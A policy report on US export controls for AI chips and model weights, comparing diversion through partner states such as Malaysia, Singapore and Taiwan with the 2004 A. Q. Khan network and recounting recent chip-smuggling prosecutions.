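# Holding partner states accountable when their nationals divert AI chips or model weights

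## How AI chips and model weights are controlled, and what diversion means

Export controls are laws that restrict what companies may sell or send to foreign buyers, usually because a hostile army or intelligence service could use the goods. Since October 2022 the United States has controlled exports of the specialised chips that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, chiefly to keep them out of China. Some of those chips have reached China anyway, some of them through partner states, which are countries that are friendly to the government setting the controls and whose firms buy, host or ship its technology. Malaysia and Singapore are the usual examples. A finished AI model is a computer file, and it could leak through the same countries.

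The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on chips. Its main tool is the licence, which a seller must get before shipping a controlled item. Officials start by presuming denial for some destinations and approval for others, so a licence requirement can be anything from a near-ban to a formality. BIS also keeps the Entity List of foreign firms and people who may receive US-controlled items only under a licence, which the agency will usually refuse. Once goods are abroad, US officials can make an end-use check, an inspection to see whether the goods are at the location and with the buyer named in the paperwork.

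### Why chips and weights count as strategic goods

Advanced chips also run shopping sites and hospital software, so the case for controlling them rests on their other uses. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning, guide autonomous weapons, improve the calculations behind nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and track its own citizens. It added that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made it hard to tell which goods would end up in a weapons programme. If a seller cannot tell a harmless Chinese buyer from a dangerous one, a rule that depends on the buyer's purpose does little, which favours a rule for the whole country. This report later returns to that reasoning as it applies to friendlier governments.

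Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has the file can run the model. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a model's design and much of its supporting code are often public or open to reverse engineering, but without trained weights its output is meaningless, and producing the weights of an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips running for several months or more. Someone who holds the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that developers build in, such as those that stop a model from helping with a chemical weapon. Chip controls and weight controls therefore both restrict access to advanced models. A country without the chips cannot easily train such a model, but it could still run one if it obtained the weights.

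US export rules also still apply to an item after it has left the country. If an American firm sells a rack of AI servers to a company in Singapore, that sale is an export. If the Singapore company sends the rack on to a company in Malaysia, that is a re-export, and the US rules for Malaysia apply even though neither party is American. If the Malaysian company then hands the rack to another firm in Malaysia, or puts it to a different use, that can count as a transfer within the country, which may need its own licence. BIS's foreign direct product rules also cover items that a foreign factory makes with American technology, software or tools, so a chip can fall under US law without ever having been in the United States.

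### The rules from October 2022 to May 2025

The first rules, issued in October 2022, required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to China or to transfer them within China. BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial. The rules did not cover a Malaysian or Singaporean company buying for its own use.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from November of that year, extended the licence requirement in two ways. First, it covered more destinations. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and the rule applied to groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for members that also belong to certain groups of closer partners. D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. For countries outside D:5 and Macau, BIS would presume approval. Second,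 a firm anywhere in the world now needed a licence if its headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a D:5 country, so a Beijing company could no longer lawfully buy through a Malaysian subsidiary without one.

Parentage rules are only as good as the seller's knowledge of who owns the buyer. When BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it cited reports of Chinese companies that had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips. The rule required a licence for the most advanced chips to every destination in the world. It then sorted the world into tiers:

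- Eighteen partners (twelve European countries, with Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan) kept more or less free access, so long as buyers there certified that they would follow certain conditions.
- China and the other arms-embargoed countries stayed under the strict rules they already had.
- Everyone else, which meant Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates along with most of the world, got a national allowance. BIS would presume approval up to the ceiling and refuse licences beyond it.

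BIS counted the allowance in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak calculating speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The new worldwide requirement covered chips scoring 4,800 or more, as well as some lower-scoring chips with high performance for their size. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores 15,832. The allowance for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP per country, or roughly 50,000 H100s. BIS had separate routes for small orders and for data-centre operators it had vetted.

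The rule bears on the argument over partner states because under it BIS graded countries partly on what their governments did, before any particular firm there had violated export controls. One test for a place among the eighteen was whether the government had taken measures to prevent diversion. A government outside that group could have its country's allowance raised by up to 100 per cent if it gave Washington assurances about protecting the chips.

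The Diffusion Rule also covered model weights. *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes these as the first export controls on weights. They applied to closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. BIS would presumptively deny licences to export these weights outside the United States and the eighteen partners. The rule did not cover published weights or closed models weaker than the best published one, since there would be little reason to divert them. Customers could still use a controlled model over the internet without a licence, because that gives them the model's answers but not its weights.

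None of this took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The second objection is an early version of one that partner governments make about any measure aimed at a whole country. BIS told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, but it did not yet publish a formal repeal. Lawyers at Baker McKenzie pointed out in *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* that the text therefore stayed in the regulations.

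In the summer of 2025, an American server maker could fill an order from a data-centre company in Malaysia without applying for a licence if the customer had no Chinese parent and was not on the Entity List, and the server maker did not know that the goods were headed for a forbidden buyer. (In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability.) Malaysia was in none of the groups that the October 2023 rule covered, and officials had orders not to enforce the worldwide requirement of January 2025. The same was true for an order from Singapore.

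The lack of a licence also made enforcement harder. BIS had defended the worldwide requirement partly because it would show the government where advanced chips were, who held them and for what purpose. Without an application, the government could not review the sale beforehand or attach security conditions. If the Malaysian customer meant to send the servers to China, the clearest breach of US law might come only when a foreign company shipped them onward from outside the United States. American officials would then depend a good deal on the local authorities.

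That gap stayed open until 19 November 2026, when BIS began to require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "AI", following an executive order. Other US documents since autumn 2026 do the same, but the terms still refer to the same chips. Policy towards China itself loosened a little in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

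### Smuggling, renting and copying

Diversion means sending a controlled item to a user or country for which its export was not authorised. People often use the word for three different things, of which smuggling is the only one that clearly fits this definition.

Smuggling is the physical form of diversion. A company in a permitted country buys the chips, and someone then ships them to China without a licence, perhaps with false papers or through a transit state, a country through which the goods pass or only appear to pass. An end-use check can in principle discover that the chips are missing from where they should be.

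In an arrangement known as remote access, a data centre in Malaysia buys chips, keeps them and sells computing time over the internet to a customer in China, so an inspector would find no servers missing. Whether this was legal is disputed. The October 2023 rule required a licence for chips in third countries that were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but according to a lawyers' commentary in the National Law Review (2026), it did not expressly extend those words to computing time sold as a service. Many companies concluded that Chinese firms could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. According to the same commentary, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips as data centres were built to serve Chinese demand. Import figures are therefore poor evidence of smuggling, since many of the chips may have gone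 where the buyers said they would.

In November 2026 BIS took the position that the 2023 wording had covered renting all along, at least where a Chinese company is a data centre's main user. Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), calls the agency's claims about past arrangements "significant but contestable". The Diffusion Rule is some evidence against BIS's reading. It required buyers in the eighteen partner countries to certify that they would not rent out enough computing power to train a frontier model to companies from outside those countries, which seems odd if renting to Chinese firms already needed a licence. But the certificate also covered customers from many other countries, so it does not settle the point. The position is clearer for future sales. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre will give companies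 with parents from China or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s. Data centres inside the United States fall outside this rule, because chips installed there have never been exported.

Model weights can be diverted by copying, without any chips being moved. An employee, a hacker or a careless host can duplicate the weights and send them abroad. The original file stays where it was, so finding it there doesn't rule out a second copy. In January 2025, BIS warned that a thief could send weights anywhere in the world immediately, and that after even one diversion it would be hard to stop them spreading. A government can limit the damage from diverted chips by seizing smuggled servers or cutting off a rental customer, but it has no comparable remedy for a copied file. Yet weights now have less legal protection than chips, because the November 2026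 repeal removed the classification that BIS had created for them. Passing on stolen weights may well break other laws, but there is no longer an export control written specifically for weights.

Smuggling servers, renting computing power and copying model weights also differ in what a host government could reasonably have noticed. Smuggling leaves records such as customs declarations, freight bookings and company registrations. To detect renting, officials would have to examine the customer contracts of data centres that are otherwise doing ordinary business. Copying weights may leave no trace that a customs service would see. If a state is held responsible for diversion it failed to stop, these differences ought to affect how much responsibility it bears.

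### Penalising a firm or penalising a country

An individual-level measure places a burden or restriction on a named firm or person. The October 2022 rule contained one alongside its controls on China as a whole. BIS tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, a change that did not apply to other Chinese organisations. It had listed four of the 28 in 2015 over supercomputers that it believed were used for nuclear explosive work.

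A state-level measure applies to everyone in a country, whatever they have done. The November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries is an example, although it exempts buyers with American parent companies if the sellers file reports. Imposing such a measure doesn't require accusing the country's government of anything. BIS justified the licence requirement by citing the risk of diversion, and the January 2025 allowances would have applied even to countries where no one had diverted chips. A penalty for a government that knew of evasion on its territory and let it continue is harsher and requires a different kind of proof.

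In 2004, after the exposure of the network through which the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology abroad, the United States penalised people and companies but not the Pakistani state. The question is whether governments should respond the same way when a partner state's nationals divert AI chips or model weights, or impose consequences on the state itself, and if so for what conduct.

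## What the United States did after the Khan network was exposed in 2004

Khan learned about uranium enrichment in the early 1970s while working in the Netherlands for a contractor to URENCO, a European nuclear consortium. In 1976 he returned to Pakistan with secret plans for a centrifuge, a machine that spins uranium gas to concentrate the kind of uranium a bomb needs. Pakistan lacked the industry to build an enrichment plant by itself, so Khan bought parts abroad through a network of suppliers, according to *Pakistan's Nuclear Proliferation Activities and the Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission*, a May 2005 Congressional Research Service report. From the 1980s he also used the network to sell nuclear technology to other governments.

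### What the network sold, and through which countries

President George W. Bush described the network in a speech on 11 February 2004, which the White House published as *President Announces New Measures to Counter the Threat of WMD* (2004). He said Khan and his associates had supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea with centrifuge designs and parts, and in some cases complete centrifuges. They had also sold a nuclear weapon design and uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process. Khan put designs on computer disks, so copies could outlast the network, and model weights pose the same problem.

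Libya's order involved people and firms in half a dozen countries. In 2001 B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai whom Bush called Khan's deputy, brought a contract to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a Malaysian machining firm with about 30 permanent staff. Tahir said the work was for the oil and gas industry, according to the Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004). The aluminium came from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company. Urs Tinner, whose father supplied the network from Switzerland, set up the machines. He took back each drawing once the staff had finished the part, and took his computer's hard disk when he left.

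SCOPE sent four shipments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003, under a contract worth about 13 million ringgit. Tahir then put the parts on a German-owned ship bound for Libya, whose manifest listed "used machine parts". American and British intelligence officers had followed the cargo, and on 4 October 2003 investigators searched the ship at the Italian port of Taranto. They found thousands of aluminium components in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo.

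Tahir also told the police that Selim Alguadis, a Turkish engineer, had provided electrical cabinets and voltage regulators, and that Gotthard Lerch, a German living in Switzerland, had tried to buy pipes in South Africa for a workshop in Libya. These are one suspect's claims, though the United States later sanctioned both men. During the earlier buying for Pakistan's own plants, two members of the network based in South Africa forged order forms for German equipment and then sent the equipment to Dubai, according to court documents described in *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (Fitzpatrick, 2007). Fitzpatrick was drawing on *Nuclear Black Markets*, a dossier on the network that he had edited for the International Institute for Strategic Studies.

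It is harder to establish how involved the Pakistani state was in the sales. Fitzpatrick described its complicity as a spectrum. At one end, the government authorised and paid for Khan's purchases for its own nuclear programme, and its embassies in Europe sent material home in diplomatic pouches until at least the late 1990s. At the other end, Fitzpatrick judged the sales to Libya to be almost entirely private business that the state did not control. Yet Tahir told the Malaysian police that uranium and complete centrifuges had been flown from Pakistan to Libya, which would have been difficult without someone in authority deliberately ignoring the shipments. The Congressional Research Service reported that most proliferation experts thought parts of the military and the nuclear establishment must have helped Khan, but it also called the evidence of official involvement in the network "largely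 circumstantial".

### Who paid and who did not

Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nonproliferation* (2005) quotes Jim Walsh, a Harvard specialist, calling Pakistan the most important illicit exporter of nuclear technology in history. The Pakistani government pardoned Khan within days but continued to restrict his movements. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, noted that Bush did not mention the pardon in his speech.

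Washington imposed no penalty on the Pakistani state. Bush said that Pervez Musharraf, the general who had led Pakistan since a 1999 coup, had promised to share what he learned and had assured the United States that Pakistan would never again be a source of proliferation. The Taipei Times (2004) observed that Bush avoided criticising Musharraf's government, although the Pakistani military controlled the nuclear programme. Later that year the United States made Pakistan a major non-NATO ally, which gave it easier access to American military equipment. Congress also funded the first year of a five-year, $3 billion package of economic and military aid.

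The United States did not sanction Khan's associates until 12 January 2009, when the State Department's *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009) announced measures against 13 people, including Khan, and three private companies. The measures mostly cut them off from US government contracts, import markets and export credit. For ten of the people, the government also froze any property under American jurisdiction. The freeze would hurt someone with business in the United States, but it would probably not affect a retired scientist in Islamabad much.

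The State Department expected reporters to ask whether the sanctions were toothless. Its *Pre-Notification of Sanctions* (2009), a secret cable to the embassy in Islamabad that later leaked, suggested replying that the sanctions would signal opposition, expose the people involved and deter others. Officials attributed the delay to the complexity of the case and their wish to sanction the whole group at once. They declined to say why the list omitted Khan Research Laboratories, the Pakistani laboratory where Khan and several of the other sellers worked, or whether they had spared the Tinner family because its members had spied for the United States. Penalties on individuals therefore also left room for political exceptions.

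Criminal prosecution was left to the countries where the middlemen lived. By 2009, according to the State Department, many of Khan's associates were in custody, facing trial or convicted. Fitzpatrick (2007) had earlier given a less encouraging account in *Nuclear Black Markets*, his testimony to Congress on the dossier. Only a handful of the roughly 40 people publicly linked to Khan were in prison, the sentences so far had been fairly light, and Pakistan had prosecuted nobody. He said this was partly because intelligence is difficult to use as evidence in court, and partly because the network had not broken any laws in some of the countries that Khan used.

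Malaysia seems to have been one of them. Its police cleared SCOPE, concluding that the managers had not known what the parts were for and that Malaysian law did not control them. There was reason to be wary of this verdict because the prime minister's son controlled the company, as Dawn's *Malaysia to investigate N-related supply* (2004) reported. The technical defence is more persuasive. The police showed photographs of the seized parts to Malaysia's own nuclear specialists, who found it difficult to confirm that the parts belonged to a centrifuge because other industries use similar components. When the State Department announced its sanctions five years later, it thanked the governments of Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates, Switzerland, Germany, Turkey, South Africa and Pakistan for helping to shut the network down.

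Bush did propose some rules for whole countries. One of his seven proposals would have let states import equipment for civilian nuclear programmes only if they had signed the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives international inspectors wider access. Malaysia had not signed, so the rule would have restricted what it could buy without accusing its government of anything, much as the chip licence requirement of November 2026 does. But the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the group of exporting countries that would have had to adopt the rule, had still not done so in June 2007, when Fitzpatrick told Congress that Brazil was the last member opposed. Another proposal, for a UN resolution requiring every state to criminalise proliferation, soon became Security Council Resolution 1540.

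### Why Washington spared Pakistan

The official reason for not penalizing the Pakistani government was a lack of evidence. In its 2009 cable, the State Department instructed the embassy to tell Pakistan that American officials had examined the transfer of weapon designs to Libya and concluded that the Pakistani government was not involved. If evidence of involvement emerged later, Pakistan "could face much more severe penalties" than the individuals had. This threat rested on existing law. In October 2001 the president had waived the nuclear sanctions then in force against Pakistan, but the waiver would end if Pakistan gave a non-nuclear state important weapon design information, knowing that the recipient meant to use it for a bomb. A government that had only failed to supervise Khan would not clearly have met that condition.

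The finding also depended on what Pakistan let American officials learn. If asked whether the Pakistani government had at least known about the network, spokesmen were instructed to reply that it had denied any involvement and that "we have no information to refute this". But Pakistan had refused to let American intelligence officers question Khan. The State Department said it did not need direct access to him because it had other sources, yet in 2009 it could not say whether the network had had other customers.

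Practical concerns also lay behind the legal reasoning. The United States was fighting al-Qaeda and the Taliban in neighboring Afghanistan. The 9/11 Commission had argued for long-term support of Musharraf, both to keep his help against terrorism and to keep Pakistan's nuclear weapons away from extremists. American officials also wanted information about Khan's customers, and Pakistan was holding and interrogating the people who had it. An open breach might have ended that cooperation and weakened Musharraf, whose alliance with Washington was already unpopular at home.

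Critics mainly complained that Washington had made this trade before and lost by it. According to the Congressional Research Service, President Carter cut off aid in April 1979 over Pakistan's secret enrichment programme, then reversed course after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Congress allowed the sanctions to be waived and funded $3.2 billion in aid over six years, during which Pakistan kept building its bomb. In 2004, *The New Republic*'s "Indefensible" criticised Bush for praising an assurance that Musharraf might not have been able to honour. Fitzpatrick thought that light sentences abroad and the lack of prosecutions in Pakistan would do too little to deter the next network.

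Some critics wanted a limited penalty rather than a complete break. Members of Congress introduced bills to make aid to Pakistan depend on its cooperation over Khan. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the research service suggested that the administration could withhold F-16 fighter jets until Pakistan cooperated better, and thought this might be the least risky way to apply pressure.

Whether penalties on Pakistan would have worked is uncertain. Pakistan was under sanctions for much of the time that Khan was selling. President George H. W. Bush suspended most economic and all military aid in 1990, and Pakistan remained ineligible for most of it until after September 2001. Khan's dealings with Libya ran from the early 1990s to 2002, and those with North Korea reportedly began in the mid-1990s. However, Washington had imposed the sanctions over Pakistan's own weapons and, later, over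 a coup and unpaid debts, so the government could not have had them lifted by stopping Khan. They are evidence that general hardship did not make Pakistan police its scientists, but they reveal little about how it would have responded to a penalty it could end by policing them.

### Source states and transit states

Pakistan was a source state, because the diverted technology came from its own programme. Several of the sellers worked at the laboratory that enriched its uranium. AI chip technology comes from American companies, so the closest counterparts in the Khan affair to today's partner states are Dubai and Malaysia, not Pakistan. Dubai was a transit state, where Tahir received parts and sent them on. Malaysia fits that description less well because a factory there made the parts, though apparently without knowing their purpose.

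The precedent supports leniency towards partner states today only if the United States was right to spare Pakistan. If it was, it would be odd to punish a government whose territory private traders had used, when one whose own laboratory staff had sold weapons technology faced no penalty. But the practical reasons for sparing Pakistan don't transfer well. Malaysia, for example, has no nuclear weapons for extremists to seize, so its claim to leniency has to rest on how little its government knew and what it did once it found out.

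Malaysia cooperated fairly well with investigators. CIA and MI6 officers took the allegations to the Malaysian police on 10 November 2003. The police briefed the prime minister three days later, and on 20 February 2004 they published a report naming Tahir's alleged partners across Europe. Such help is one of the better arguments against penalising a transit state, since investigators need local police to find documents and question witnesses. Malaysia's help had limits, though, and the day after the report came out, the foreign minister would not say what would happen to Tahir, according to Dawn's *Malaysia silent on fate of middleman* (2004).

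A partner government would find it harder to claim it did not know about smuggled chips than Malaysia did with the centrifuge parts. Trained specialists could not confidently identify an aluminium ring as part of a centrifuge, but a rack of AI servers is a finished product with a known maker and use. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates have since passed export-control laws, so they can no longer say that their law does not cover such goods. The argument is weaker for rented computing power, which is harder for a government to notice than smuggling.

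The United States also has a more direct form of pressure than it had in 2004. It did not supply Khan's centrifuges, so punishing Pakistan would have meant withholding something unrelated, such as aid or fighter jets. It does control the supply of advanced chips, and if chips are diverted through a country, BIS can require licences for further chips going there. This reduces the number available to divert even if the government does not change its behaviour, so the case for it depends less on the government's guilt. Licensing also burdens honest buyers, which was much less of a concern with centrifuge parts for Libya.

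The case from those years most like chip smuggling was a separate one, that of Asher Karni, which the Congressional Research Service described in the same report. Karni, an Israeli trader living in South Africa, wanted to buy American triggered spark gaps for a customer in Pakistan. These fast electrical switches are used in machines that break up kidney stones, but they can also detonate a nuclear weapon. When the manufacturer asked for proof of an export licence, Karni had a New Jersey company order them, with a South African hospital falsely listed as the recipient. Sellers needed no licence to send such goods to South Africa, because it belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Karni took advantage of looser American rules for a friendly country, as a smuggler could do with chips for Malaysia before November 2026.

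American agents were watching, and the manufacturer disabled the switches before shipping them. Agents arrested Karni in January 2004 when he landed in Denver for a skiing holiday, and he pleaded guilty. In April 2005 a grand jury indicted his customer, Humayun Khan, who was no relation to A. Q. Khan, but he remained free in Pakistan. The Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security had asked to send investigators there, but the State Department reportedly blocked the request. Prosecutors could reach the middleman because he travelled to the United States, but they needed Pakistan's cooperation to reach the buyer, and parts of the US government were reluctant to press for it.

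## How chips were diverted through Southeast Asia, Taiwan and the Gulf

In most chip-smuggling cases, as in Asher Karni's, the goods leave the United States with papers naming a permitted buyer in a friendly country, and much of the evidence about where they went stays abroad. By 1 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), five American prosecutions had named 14 defendants. Some have pleaded guilty, which establishes only their own conduct, and the remaining charges are allegations. Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan have also opened investigations, which give a better idea than the American cases of what their governments knew.

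### The 27 servers sent to Kuala Lumpur

On 1 October 2026, federal authorities arrested Greg Lui, who owned Earthmade Computer, a private company near Los Angeles that resold servers. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), officials accused him of using false papers and shipments through third countries to smuggle servers to China, and an FBI official said that he had sold them to the Chinese government. No court has yet tested the charges.

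Prosecutors described one order in detail. According to STL.News' *California Man Charged in $300M China AI Chip Scheme* (2026), Lui emailed an associate in January 2024 that a Malaysian company wanted 70 servers. The email included a compliance form in which the company acknowledged that American rules barred it from sending the servers on to restricted countries. Later that month Lui ordered 27 servers containing Nvidia H100 chips from an American manufacturer for about $7.6 million. A packing list showed them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*.

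That email is the most direct allegation in any of these cases that someone in a partner government heard about a diversion, but it is thin evidence against Malaysia. The newspaper's account neither identifies the official nor describes a reply. The co-conspirator may have been answering an awkward question from a customs officer or reporting to an official who was helping the smugglers, and the government's responsibility depends heavily on which it was. If the email is genuine, at least one Malaysian official heard about the diversion well before the police opened an investigation in April 2025. An honest official might still have seen nothing to prosecute, since Malaysia did not require a permit to re-export American AI chips until July 2025.

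Malaysian companies also supplied much of the money. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reported that two shipping companies in Malaysia paid Earthmade more than $176 million in the first ten months of 2024, over half the value of the servers that Lui allegedly smuggled. A bank or tax authority could in principle have asked why shipping companies were paying a Californian computer dealer so much, although that is easier to see after the indictment.

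Prosecutors have firmer proof against Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman who pleaded guilty in 2025 to smuggling H100 and H200 chips. According to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* (2025), he sent his first batch to Singapore in November 2024 and then on to Hong Kong without the necessary licence. The shipping papers described the goods only as computer servers. Prosecutors estimated that about $50 million worth of chips reached China through his scheme. According to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), they said law enforcement had stopped roughly another $100 million worth.

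Other smugglers allegedly used Thailand. Four people in the United States face charges of buying Nvidia chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that prosecutors say never did any property business. According to Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs*, the group exported about 400 A100 chips, an older Nvidia model, through countries including Malaysia and Thailand before investigators stopped two further shipments. Prosecutors accused three more people of seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian company to ship to China through Thailand, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. These accounts focus on front companies and false papers and contain little about what Thai or Malaysian officials knew.

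### Dummy servers and the Super Micro case

The largest American prosecution involves servers made by Super Micro Computer, a California company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* names three defendants: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro.

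Liaw and Chang allegedly arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as though for its own use. Many of the servers went from American factories to the manufacturer's facilities in Taiwan and on to the buyer. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The buyer purchased about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, but they do not give a total.

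Those few weeks were the last before companies were due to comply with the Diffusion Rule. The Justice Department did not draw this connection in its announcement, and the timing may be a coincidence. But it is what one would expect if the smugglers thought they were about to lose a destination where nobody reviewed their orders in advance.

To get through inspections, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working copies of the real ones. They used some in an August 2025 audit by the manufacturer, whose compliance team recorded 2,107 servers. Before a later inspection by the US Commerce Department, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, moved them onto the dummies and their boxes, and repacked the dummies. Surveillance cameras filmed them. EconoTimes dated the recording to 18 December 2025, the day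 before the inspection, and reported that Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea agreement, which EconoTimes dated to 12 November 2026, requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large, and prosecutors believe he is in Taiwan, so the United States may again need another government's help to reach a suspect, as it did with Humayun Khan.

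The Justice Department did not name the buyer or its country. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* described it as a Thailand-based company and reported that the servers went to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which has denied receiving them. Even if the buyer was Thai, the case does not show that Thailand's government knew. The deception fooled the manufacturer's own auditors, who knew the product and had a legal reason to look. A customs officer would have had to open the unmarked boxes as they left the country or ask why a Thai company needed $2.5 billion worth of servers. It is more reasonable to expect a government to question the size of the purchase, which does not require recognising a fake.

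### Taiwan's own indictment

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung indicted several managers over servers containing Nvidia's B300, a newer chip than the H100. *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) reported nine defendants, including Nvidia and Super Micro staff. *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reported eight, and described them as senior managers from Taiwanese firms and the Taiwan branches of international companies. Prosecutors allege that 74 of the 130 servers entered China.

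Taiwan was one of the eighteen partners that the Diffusion Rule favoured, so the charges suggest that a close partner with working courts can also be a smuggling route. They also show Taiwan acting against employees of companies that are very important to its economy. The indictment came five months after the American one, but that does not show that Washington prompted Taiwan's prosecutors, who may have started well before they filed charges.

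### Singapore's fraud charges

Singapore began earlier. Its police raided 22 locations on 26 February 2025 and charged three men the next day. K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said that an anonymous tip had started the investigation. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), he said that the United States had made no request about the matter. Some reporting has traced the case to an American inquiry into whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through third countries, but Shanmugam said the Singapore case was unrelated. Outsiders cannot check where the tip came from, but the raids show that Singapore acted without a formal American request.

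Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors brought fraud charges. Their main charge is that between November 2023 and February 2025, three executives of the Aperia Group, a local technology business, falsely told the server makers Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user. The police separately charged Li Ming, a Chinese national, with making a similar claim about the company Luxuriate Your Life.

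Under the law used in this case, prosecutors have to show that the defendants lied about who would use the servers, and the evidence for that is mostly in Singapore. They don't have to show that the servers reached China. A guilty verdict would therefore leave open whether any American export rule had been broken, and whether anybody in Malaysia, the servers' last known destination, was involved. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that Singapore could not tell what happened outside its borders, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* (2025), and he asked both Malaysia and the United States for information.

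Police have since charged Aperia's finance director, in April 2026, and four companies, in July. On 13 November they charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two firms he helped run, according to Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026). The two firms bought 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions. Police treat those servers as the proceeds of fraud, so Shi faces 41 money-laundering charges, each carrying up to ten years in prison. Police have also blocked the sale of a mansion worth about S$55 million, which Aperia's chief executive, Alan Wei, allegedly paid for with illicit profits. Wei's lawyer has called the charges against him misguided.

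Estimates of the value at stake vary with what they cover. A law firm's note, Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*, put the original case at over $390 million. According to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* (2026), the 917 servers were worth more than $100 million, and the authorities do not claim that all of them contained Nvidia chips. Some probably held cheaper chips. If the total was close to $100 million, each server cost about $110,000, while Lui allegedly paid about $282,000 for each server with H100s.

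### What Malaysia knew and did

The Malaysian government almost certainly knew of the problem after 3 March 2025, when Shanmugam said publicly that the servers had gone to Malaysia. Malaysian police opened an investigation the following month, but the home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, disclosed it only in November 2026, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*. He said officers were examining whether smugglers had used Malaysia as a transit hub, and the trade ministry was leading a wider inquiry involving customs, the tax authority and the central bank. He would not say whether investigators had found evidence to support the allegations.

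In July 2025 Malaysia began to require a permit under its Strategic Trade Act 2010 for anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips or moving them through the country. Importing the chips still needed no permit, according to a trade ministry statement reported in The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (2026). Malaysian officers can enforce the rule when chips leave, but the government does not learn from it who brought them in. Malaysia also says that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls, though its permit requirement comes close to doing so in practice because it singles out chips by their American origin.

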